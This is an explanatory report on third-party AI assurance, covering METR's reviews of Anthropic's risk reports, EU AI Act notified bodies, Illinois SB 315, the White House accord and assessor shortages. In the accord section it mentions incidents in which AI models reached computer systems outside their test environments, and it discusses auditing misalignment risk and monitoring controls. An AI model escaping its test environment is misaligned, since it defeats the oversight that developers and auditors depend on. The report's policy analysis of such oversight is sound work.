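# Third-party AI assurance in law and policy: the unsolved problems

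## What is third-party AI assurance, and who takes part in it?

In third-party AI assurance, an outside body checks an AI system, or the company that develops it, against stated criteria so that other people can rely on the result. The outside body, or assessor, may be an accounting firm, a testing laboratory, a certification company or a research nonprofit. The practice comes from older fields such as product safety and financial reporting. Governments now want it for AI, though it is an open question whether the checks are reliable enough for this use. The EU's AI Act requires outside assessors for some high-risk systems, Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and six US companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

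The AI company Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes many numbered claims about the safety of its models. Two of them are that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. A regulator wants to know whether the company has kept to its own safety policy. A bank that builds software on the model wants to know what risks it is exposing its customers to, and a member of the public may only want to know whether to worry. They cannot examine the training or question the staff, and they know that Anthropic sells the models.

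METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most capable ("frontier") models, had more access and read a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The section concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2 and the company called a factor above 2 plausible. METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

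So outsiders learned something from METR that they could not have learned from the public report, but they could not check it. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Anyone who accepts METR's conclusion is trusting METR's skill and honesty instead of Anthropic's.

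### Who checks, and what to call the check

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) warns that writers on AI use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" so loosely that the words risk losing their meaning. Older industries have firmer definitions. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary standard, classifies checks by who performs them. A first-party check comes from the organisation that provides the thing being checked or is itself being checked, as when Anthropic tests its own model. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest, such as a bank that tries out a chatbot before buying it. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

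The ISO/IEC standard treats a company's internal audit as first-party work if the company controls it, even when an outside consultant runs it. The standard also lists consumer-protection regulators among the second parties, because they represent users, so a government laboratory's test of a model may not count as a third-party check.

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) use a narrower definition in *Going pro?*, a study based on interviews with 15 assurance professionals and experts. They classify an assessor under contract to the company as second-party and only one without a contract as third-party, though they acknowledge that the distinction blurs in practice. ISO/IEC expressly warn against interpreting the terms by reference to contracts. METR works at Anthropic under an agreement with the company, so it is third-party under the ISO/IEC definition but second-party under the narrower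 one. Law and industry mostly follow the wider usage. Because companies commonly hire their own assessors, the narrower definition would leave few third-party checks to discuss.

Assurance activities have different names depending on what they produce. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and it need not end in a pass or a fail. OpenAI describes the outside evaluations it commissions as open-ended testing, in which teams apply their own methods. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one staff interview. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. METR took no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

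An audit examines evidence against requirements set in advance and ends in a stated conclusion about how far the company or product meets them. A 2021 New York City law, for instance, requires audits of AI hiring tools. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the nonprofit METR distinguished audits from evaluations and explained that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for checking frontier developers, nonetheless counts a METR review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first audits of the kind it proposes, at the lowest of its four levels of assurance.

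Conformity assessment, the broadest of the terms, is any demonstration that something meets specified requirements, whether by its maker or an outsider. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) points out that syringes and boilers must go through an outside assessment in the EU, and asks why the most powerful AI models should not. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product has met the requirements, though it gives no legal guarantee by itself. The ENERGY STAR label on efficient appliances is based on certification, according to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

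Accreditation means that a higher body has confirmed that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. In Britain that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. Certificates of competence in AI assurance already exist there, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) notes that no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of them.

### The chain of roles

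An assessor's verdict depends on the work of several other bodies. Carnahan and Phelps describe a fairly simple example, the American regulation of radio transmitters. The Federal Communications Commission requires that a private certification body approve each type of transmitting device. The Commission itself approves these bodies and requires them to keep checking devices after certification. They must obtain samples from the supplier or the market, check them, and report every year on what they found and what they did about devices that failed.

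AI assurance involves the same roles, and things can go wrong at each of them. Somebody sets the criteria, a company submits to the check, an assessor performs it, another body approves the assessor, a regulator acts on the outcome, and people who took no part in the process rely on it.

The criteria may not cover the danger. In an example from Carnahan and Phelps, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element cannot support the claim that the pot is electrically safe. In AI, the company being assessed often sets the criteria. Anthropic's thresholds come from its safety policy, and its August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the recent changes to that policy.

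The company may show the assessor only evidence that makes its system look good, or change the system after the assessment. Brundage and colleagues found that developers frequently update their systems without giving outsiders the access needed to reassess them. The assessor may lack the necessary skill or soften a finding to keep a client, and even a conscientious assessor may use a flawed tool. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

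Accreditation bodies approve assessors and are meant to catch the weak ones. Carnahan and Phelps explain that these bodies declare their own compliance with the standard that governs them, so the chain of approval ends in a first-party statement, although in some systems accreditors also inspect one another. Frontier AI had less than this as of January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues were still proposing an accreditation programme for its auditors.

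A regulator may treat the certificate as sufficient. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, by contrast, requires independent testing of children's products but also keeps penalties, import surveillance and a recall system. People who rely on the result may also read too much into it. Financial auditing has a persistent "expectations gap", in which the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, though auditors have a more modest mandate. Similarly, a customer could take ten days of tests on one model as an assessment of the whole company.

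### How governments and companies organise the checks

Product certification is the most familiar form of third-party AI assurance. Under the EU AI Act, assessors called notified bodies examine certain high-risk systems against the Act's requirements and issue or refuse a certificate. National notifying authorities designate and monitor these assessors. Certification suits products with a stated purpose.

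A statutory audit, such as the one Illinois will require, examines the developer. Brundage and colleagues favour this wider scope because risk arises from models, hardware and governance together, and because a model can do harm before the company releases it to anyone. A third approach, common in recent US proposals, leaves the testing to private assessors but requires a state to approve them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes these assessors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), as bodies that could certify models against specific claims or requirements.

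Embedded assessors are newer. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions. Embedded assessors can observe a model during training and talk to the people who build it. Anthropic has a second such partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to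 fund them.

Voluntary certification needs no law, because companies will pay for a certification mark if buyers avoid products without one. Underwriters Laboratories built a business this way. The nearest British equivalent for AI is a service from the British Standards Institution, which examines a system's algorithms, models and datasets. The service draws on technical standards but does not yet lead to a certificate against them.

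Choosing among these arrangements partly means choosing between deep access and definite criteria. An embedded assessor may see nearly everything but have no agreed standard to judge it by. A notified body has legal requirements to apply, but it applies them to a product whose scope someone has already defined. This is awkward for a general-purpose model, which customers will use in ways nobody listed.

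### Why use outsiders at all?

The first reason is the company's incentives. A developer that wants to release a model soon is a poor judge of whether the model is ready, and its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Soder and Oueslati add that AI testers have unusual discretion over method, so a biased tester has many ways to reach a convenient answer. They cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as proof that internal checks fail. Enron and Wirecard are weak examples, since both had outside auditors, and Brundage and colleagues use the same two cases to show how auditing breaks down.

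A stronger argument for third-party assurance is that some of the information a reader would need to check a developer's claims is dangerous to publish or is a legitimate trade secret, so transparency alone is not enough. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for letting assessors in. Assurance could also help small firms that build on a large AI company's model. Large car makers can demand certificates from their suppliers, but these small firms usually have to accept the terms on offer. One credible assessment could serve thousands of them, none of which could afford its own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, accepts that outside assessments can, "where appropriate", confirm safety claims and supplement a developer's expertise.

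Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public supervision, partly because they doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists or adapt as fast as the models change. They would also rather not concentrate all oversight in one institution. Several of them work for organisations that assess or certify, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have a stake in the proposal. Their best example of outside testing that led developers to fix problems before release comes from the British and American government institutes. This is good evidence for outside checks, but it does little to show that private firms should do the checking.

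Self-assessment is the cheapest alternative. Carnahan and Phelps say that regulators generally accept a supplier's own declaration where the consequences of a defect are minor, where penalties are adequate, or where somebody can remove a bad product from the market. Many AI systems fit that description, but a frontier model that might help someone build a weapon does not. If the developer has released the model's weights for download, it cannot recall the copies.

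A public agency could inspect AI systems instead, as the US Department of Agriculture inspects meat and poultry. Some current proposals would have a government body approve AI systems before release, or create a single independent or semi-independent testing entity. This removes the commercial tie between assessor and client, but it brings the staffing problem that Brundage and colleagues describe.

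Liability lets a company decide how to be safe and makes it pay if it gets this wrong and someone is harmed. It works badly when the harm is hard to trace to one system or too large for the company to pay for. It also depends on courts knowing what counts as reasonable care, which is unsettled for frontier AI. Audits could help by recording whether a company followed recognised practice. But the same record could also protect the company against claims from people it has injured. This is one way an assessment system might, in the words of the Center for Democracy and Technology, "do more to protect AI companies than people".

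### What a useful assessment needs

According to Carnahan and Phelps, the value of any assessment depends on the assessor's competence, consistency and impartiality, and on the adequacy of the standards. The UK government lists scarce skills, immature standards and poor access to information among the barriers to its own assurance market. Together, these points give four conditions for assurance. The assessor must be competent to judge the system. It must be independent, which for ISO/IEC means free from the company's control, and it should also be impartial, meaning free from bias about the outcome, since an independent assessor can still be biased. It must have access to the evidence that matters. And it needs criteria, set in advance, for what counts as good enough.

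Strength in one aspect of third-party assurance, such as access to information, does not make up for weakness in another, such as independence in choosing the standard. METR's work with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 illustrates this. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic held a right to veto publication, which it did not use. By November, METR had access to far more material and the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic had still written the early warning threshold against which METR judged the models.

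## Which laws and agreements now call for outside assessors?

Few AI laws both require an outside assessment and set the criteria for it. The EU AI Act does both, but for far fewer systems than people commonly suppose. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire auditors, but the developers will write many of the criteria themselves. Under the White House accord of September 2026, companies choose their auditors and write their own standards, and the government has announced no penalty for a company that does neither.

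### When EU law requires a notified body

The AI Act's main requirements apply to high-risk AI systems and cover risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things. A provider must show that its system meets them before putting it on the market. Under Article 43, whether the provider may show this alone or needs an outside assessor depends on where the system falls in the Act's annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, from face recognition to exam marking. Annex I lists older EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

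Biometrics, the first entry in Annex III, covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. Under Article 43(1), a provider of such a system may choose between doing its own assessment and going to a notified body if it has applied either harmonised standards covering the requirements or common specifications. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt where suitable standards are missing. Many summaries of the Act therefore err in stating that these systems always need a notified body. A notified body is compulsory if neither standards nor specifications exist, or if the provider has not applied them in full. It is also compulsory for any part of a standard that the EU has published with a restriction.

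For biometrics, the outside assessor is a substitute for standards. A company that wants to sell a face-recognition system for stadium entrances before the standards are finished has to hire a notified body. A competitor that later follows the finished standards could sell an identical system on its own declaration of conformity. Demand for outside assessors of biometric systems could therefore fall as standards are completed.

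When a notified body does take part, it follows the procedure in Annex VII. It assesses the provider's quality management system, which covers how the company designs, tests and monitors its AI, and examines the product's technical documentation. If both are satisfactory, it issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for an Annex III system, and keeps auditing the quality management system during that time. The provider normally chooses the notified body, but if police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

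Annex III has seven other entries: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as public benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Providers of these systems assess their own compliance through a procedure that the Act calls internal control. The provider checks its quality management system, reviews its technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who receives housing benefit can thus enter the EU market without any third-party assurance. The provider may also conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, as long as the provider documents its reasoning and the system does not profile people.

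The legislators explain this narrow scope in *Recital 125* of the Act. They acknowledge that complex and risky systems call for third-party assessment, but limit it "at least in an initial phase" because the people who certify products before sale are experienced in product safety, and AI systems outside products pose different kinds of risk.

This reasoning has some merit. A laboratory that tests lift brakes has no ready method for deciding whether a hiring tool treats older applicants fairly. But certifiers will not acquire such a method while providers assess themselves, so the initial phase could last a long time. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can end it without a new law by extending the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The recital may also be the source of the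 common mistake about biometrics, since it names biometrics as "the only exception" to self-assessment and omits the condition about standards.

Whichever procedure applies, the provider must repeat it after a substantial modification of the system. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider planned them in advance and described them in the documentation for the first assessment. This exception suits a fraud detector that adjusts to new data within known limits. It is less useful for a system built on a general-purpose model that the model's developer replaces every few months, because the provider may not know how the next version will behave differently.

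Article 43 does not cover the general-purpose models themselves. The Act instead requires providers of the most capable ones to evaluate them and reduce their risks. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its signatories promise to bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. So the EU does not require third-party checks of frontier models, which is the gap that Soder and Oueslati criticized.

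### Products, and the 2026 amendment

AI in a regulated product goes through the same assessment as the product. Software that looks for tumours in medical scans, for example, is a medical device, so the notified body that examines it under medical device law must also check whether it meets the AI Act's requirements. Such AI is high-risk only if it is the regulated product or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires an outside assessment. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to cars, aircraft, trains and ships, and the EU intends to build the AI requirements into the laws on those vehicles.

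The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) rewrote the rules for products and postponed the duties for all high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products were moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, nobody needs a certificate under the AI Act to sell a high-risk system in the EU, and there is no track record for judging the notified-body procedure.

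Under the new Article 43(3), the assessment of a product must cover both the AI system and the provider's quality management system. Notified bodies that already work under a product law may carry out the AI part if the authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If a system is on both lists, it follows the procedure in the product law. For example, a medical device that infers patients' emotions follows the medical device procedure, not the biometrics one.

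Some manufacturers that could assess their own products before the Act may still be able to do so. Some product laws, including the one on toys, allow self-assessment if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards covering all of the law's requirements. The amended article keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Under the next sentences of the article, however, the presence of high-risk AI does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure, and no manufacturer has to use an outside assessor only because of it. These provisions are hard to reconcile while the AI standards are incomplete. A maker of talking toys could argue that its choice is unaffected, and a regulator could reply that the toymaker has not met the condition on AI standards.

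Other changes reduce what assessors will look at. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Needing an outside assessment solely because of possible radio interference no longer makes a product's AI high-risk. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where providers can set aside particular AI requirements because the product law already gives equal or better protection. That could spare manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, but it means notified bodies preparing for 2028 do not yet know exactly which requirements they will apply.

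The amendment also divided supervision between national authorities and the AI Office, a unit of the Commission. The Office alone now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first group excludes regulated products, critical infrastructure, and most uses by police, border authorities, courts and financial institutions. If a system under the Office's supervision needs a third-party assessment before sale, Article 75(1e) makes the Office responsible for the assessment.

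However, the Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, rather than have the Office do it. The Commission can take the task away from a body that performs badly. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly.

Few systems are likely to take this path. Most Annex III uses are self-assessed and the own-model group leaves out regulated products, so the path mainly covers biometric systems for which the provider has not applied standards. An example would be a tool that reads customers' emotions from their voices, sold by an AI company and built on its own model. But the path changes whom the assessor answers to. A biometrics start-up chooses its notified body and is that body's client, whereas on this path the notified body works for a public authority, although the provider still pays.

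### Illinois and the states that stopped short of audits

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, usually called SB 315, is aimed at developers. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill had sponsors from both parties, and the state Senate approved it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none in May 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its annual audits begin a year later.

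Only large frontier developers need an audit, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The revenue test spares small firms an expensive audit, but it also exempts a well-funded start-up with little revenue, which could train an equally powerful model. Companies that only build on somebody else's model are exempt too, whatever they use it for. The hiring tool that the EU leaves to self-assessment would not get an outside check under this Illinois law either.

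Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and update it every year. The framework must cover how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and attack, governs itself, and uses third-party evaluations. It must also cover risks from models the company uses internally, which is important for an audit because a company may run its most capable model for months before customers see it. The developer must also publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

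The auditor then judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its obligations. In law, such wording generally excuses lapses that do not defeat a rule's purpose. A developer would presumably pass if it ran a promised test a week late, but should fail if it released the model without running the test. The auditor has to decide which failures matter in cases between these two, and two competent auditors might well disagree.

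The larger difficulty is that the developer writes the framework. The act specifies which subjects the framework must cover, but the company has considerable freedom to decide how strict to be on each. An auditor can readily check a promise to halt training when a model reaches a precise score on a hacking test, but would find it much harder to fail a company that promised only "appropriate" safeguards. The audit therefore provides better evidence that a company keeps its commitments than that its models are safe, and a company with strict commitments runs more risk of a bad report than one with vague commitments. Public comparison of the frameworks might counteract this if customers or regulators pay attention to them.

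SB 315 sets rules for auditors' access and for how developers report, retain and publish the results. It also exempts some of the information from the state's freedom of information law, so the public may not see everything the state sees. According to LegiScan's summary, violations carry civil penalties, but the act gives private individuals no right to sue. Someone harmed by a model therefore could not use a damning audit to bring a claim under SB 315, though the audit might still help in a case under ordinary liability law. The act also protects whistleblowers, which could help auditors because employees often know things that are not in the documents.

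California and New York require developers to publish information but do not require audits. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has the same computing and revenue thresholds as Illinois's law, and it also makes large developers publish a framework and follow it. They must disclose how much third-party evaluators helped assess a model's catastrophic risks, though it seems that a developer could comply by disclosing that none did. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the clause before passing the bill. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that required audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach.

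The Illinois audit matters beyond Illinois because large developers operate throughout the country and are unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking the company's own safety framework, but it has no auditor to detect violations. An adverse Illinois report could supply the evidence. Unlike SB 315, other American bills would require a state to license or recognise the assessors.

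A developer can also satisfy Illinois law by complying with equivalent federal rules, but no federal audit law currently exists.

### The White House accord

The federal government has a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its contents are more modest than its name suggests. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

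*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control, which followed a series of incidents in which AI models had reached computer systems outside their test environments. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls to monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess whether the controls are working. An independent committee of the board should oversee all of this and receive reports from the internal teams and the external auditor or evaluator.

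The accord borrows its structure from financial auditing. American companies have long had internal controls over their accounts, an external auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. In accounting, however, the law requires the audit, and the auditor works to detailed published standards. The accord has no such legal requirement or standards. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the firms under assessment will write the criteria together.

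The external assessor also has a narrow task, which is to find out whether the company's controls work. A company can have well-run controls around a model that it should not have built. Letting the company choose between an "auditor" and an "evaluator" loosens the assessment somewhat, since an evaluator may never give a verdict.

The accord had no deadlines in September, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.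 There is no deadline for completing an audit.

Oddly, each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor will apply. An experienced auditor may help a company write standards that can be checked, but an auditor who helped write the standards is poorly placed to say they are too weak. The deadlines are also easy to meet formally without changing much. Anthropic already has outside assessors on its premises, and a company in that position may be able to name an existing partner as its auditor.

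Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse of the technology. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which often pursues companies for breaking public promises. He also said it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", though he had just asked six companies to let auditors do so.

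Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg's description is consistent with the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But Trump opposes federal legislation for now, and Duball describes Congress as deadlocked.

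If Congress did codify the accord, developers could offer the federal audit rule as an equivalent to Illinois's. This could strengthen or weaken oversight, depending on the details. A federal law that repeated the accord's wording would extend the audit to all states, but it might let a company have only its controls audited, without an outsider checking whether it follows its published framework. Congress has also tried before to override state AI laws, so developers have some reason to prefer a mild federal rule to none.

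### Britain's voluntary market

Britain has no general law that requires outside assessment of AI. The government aims to make assurance good enough that companies will want to buy it. In its September 2025 roadmap, it proposed bringing industry and professional bodies together to write a voluntary code of ethics for assessors and define the skills they need. Professional certification would come later. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

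The case for the British sequence is that a legal duty to hire an assessor does little good while nobody can tell a competent one from an incompetent one. The EU instead wrote the duty first and then postponed it. But the British approach depends on customers asking for assurance, and the people most exposed to a bad system, such as job applicants, are seldom the customers. It also depends on ministers, who can abandon the roadmap because no statute requires them to follow it.

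| Regime | Who or what is assessed | Against what | By whom | From when | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: biometrics | The system and the provider's quality management | The Act's high-risk requirements | A notified body, or the provider itself if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| EU AI Act: other Annex III uses, such as hiring, education and benefits | The system and the provider's quality management | The Act's high-risk requirements | The provider | 2 December 2027 | Yes, but with no outside assessor |
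| EU AI Act: regulated products | The AI system as part of the product, and the provider's quality management | The product law and the Act's high-risk requirements | Whoever the product law specifies, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 | Yes |
| EU code of practice | The most capable general-purpose models | The code's safety commitments | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | August 2025 | No |
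| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Whether they have "substantially complied" with their obligations | An independent third-party auditor | 1 January 2028, then yearly | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Their published frameworks and the law's reporting duties | No outside auditor required | 1 January 2026 | Yes, but with no audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Their published frameworks and the law's reporting duties | No outside auditor required | 1 January 2027 | Yes, but with no audit |
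| White House accord | The six signatories | Whether their own controls work | An external auditor or evaluator | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for a finished audit | No |
| UK roadmap | Any company that seeks assurance | Criteria agreed with the client | Private assessors | Policy of September 2025 | No |

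## Are there enough qualified assessors?

There are too few qualified assessors, but the shortage differs between regimes. The EU lacks approved bodies, and without approval a testing company cannot issue certificates under the AI Act, however good its engineers are. Both the EU and Britain are also short of people who know enough about AI, law and auditing to judge a system, and approving more companies does not increase their number. The Illinois audits and the White House accord require only a few assessment teams, but those teams must understand the most capable models, and the developers want to hire the same specialists.

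### How a company becomes a notified body

Each EU member state first has to appoint a notifying authority. A testing company then applies to the authority in its own country and names the kinds of AI system it wants to assess. It normally attaches a certificate from the national accreditation body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes this body as the public authority that assesses and monitors private assessors. A company without a certificate can submit other evidence.

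The main requirements that the notifying authority checks, according to *Recital 126* of the Act, are independence, competence, an absence of conflicts of interest, and suitable cybersecurity. Competence largely means that a notified body must always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI and the Act's requirements.

If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the application included an accreditation certificate, and two months if it did not. If nobody objects, the company may start work. Under Article 35 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission gives each body an identification number and keeps a public list of the bodies and the activities they may carry out.

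The deadline for the first step was 2 August 2025, but most states had not completed it by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act's implementation, counted nine states with the necessary authorities in place on 17 June 2026: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed no authority. The other twelve had draft laws or announcements, and a few had appointed a market surveillance authority, but none had a notifying authority in place. Portugal had not said which body it would choose. So a testing company in 18 of the 27 member states had no authority at home to apply to.

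Germany matters more than most of these states because it is home to the TÜV companies, which inspect and certify many kinds of industrial equipment. It was still in the group with only a draft law. Its upper house cleared the implementing act in July, according to *KI-MIG*, a press release from the companies' association, TÜV-Verband. The gaps are less serious for AI providers than the count makes them look, because a certificate from a notified body in one member state is valid in all of them. A Greek start-up can hire a Danish body, although a Greek testing company that wants to become a notified body has to wait for its own government to act.

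Probably very few bodies have been designated under the AI Act so far, and there may be none. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects designation procedures to begin only after the EU and the member states have adopted implementing rules, which it thinks might happen in early 2027. Nine states have had an authority for some time, so one of them could move sooner. But designation has been slow under a similar law, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. Its rules for notified bodies took effect on 11 June 2026, and on 8 September there was still no designated body, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. Member states were supposed to aim for a sufficient number by 11 December.

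### Team-NB's warnings

Team-NB has raised the problem repeatedly. In April 2025 it called for a "well-coordinated approach" among the member states that oversee notified bodies (McCarty, 2025, *TEAM NB says AI Act will challenge member states*). In October it told the Commission that a lack of notified bodies would jeopardise enforcement and delay new products. *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) summarised its reasoning that if the rules are unclear, developers submit incomplete applications, which need extra rounds of questions and review from assessors who are already scarce.

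Team-NB also worries about cost. The Act requires notified bodies to employ specialists, and the more narrowly the authorities define each specialism, the more people a body must employ. A body might need separate experts for image recognition and language models, though neither would have enough files to fill a year. The association asked officials to consider compensating its members for the rising costs and to build on the designations they already hold.

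The 2026 amendment did not reassure Team-NB. It gave products one more year, until 2 August 2028, but Team-NB points out that legislators had let almost two years pass without making designation possible. If procedures start in early 2027, well under two years will remain for the authorities to designate the bodies and for the bodies then to assess the devices. Missing standards will complicate those assessments. Team-NB expects bottlenecks towards the deadline and says that the Act's implementation for medical devices will fail under present policies.

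Team-NB's members want to avoid paying for a second designation, so they have reason to describe the procedure as unmanageable. But they are also asking the authorities to prevent a shortage that would let them charge more. The Future of Life Institute also counted most states as late, which is the main fact behind Team-NB's complaint.

### The medical device bottleneck

The association is also speaking from experience. In 2017 the EU replaced its old medical device directives with stricter regulations, and every notified body had to obtain a new designation. Applications opened that November, and the first body received its designation in January 2019. More than 50 bodies had worked under the old directives, but only about 20 had the new designation when the main regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. The number did not return to around 50 until late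 2024.

Meanwhile, manufacturers had until May 2024 to get new certificates for products that had been on sale for years. Medtech Insight's *EU Notified Body Figures Demonstrate The Scale And Timing Of Capacity Shortfall* warned that companies that delayed might not get a review in time, and called the scale of the potential bottleneck "alarming". By October 2022 the notified bodies had received roughly 8,100 applications under the main regulation and issued about 2,000 certificates. Getting a certificate commonly took more than a year. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest.

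The strict deadline did not speed up the assessments. Legislators extended it when it became clear that hospitals might lose products they depended on, and manufacturers that had paid for early certification lost much of their advantage. Companies deciding whether to prepare for the AI Act know this history and have already seen the Act itself postponed once, so some will reasonably count on another postponement.

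Assessment procedures also took a long time to settle. Roy's *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments* describes a May 2026 regulation meant to give manufacturers more certainty in their dealings with notified bodies. The medical device regulations were nine years old by then.

If AI followed the same timetable, the first designation would come about 14 months after applications opened. With applications opening in early 2027, that would be spring 2028, a few months before the duties for products begin in August 2028. The medical device extensions make the timing worse, because the bodies that will assess AI in medical devices must also finish the old backlog, and that August date falls between the two extended deadlines.

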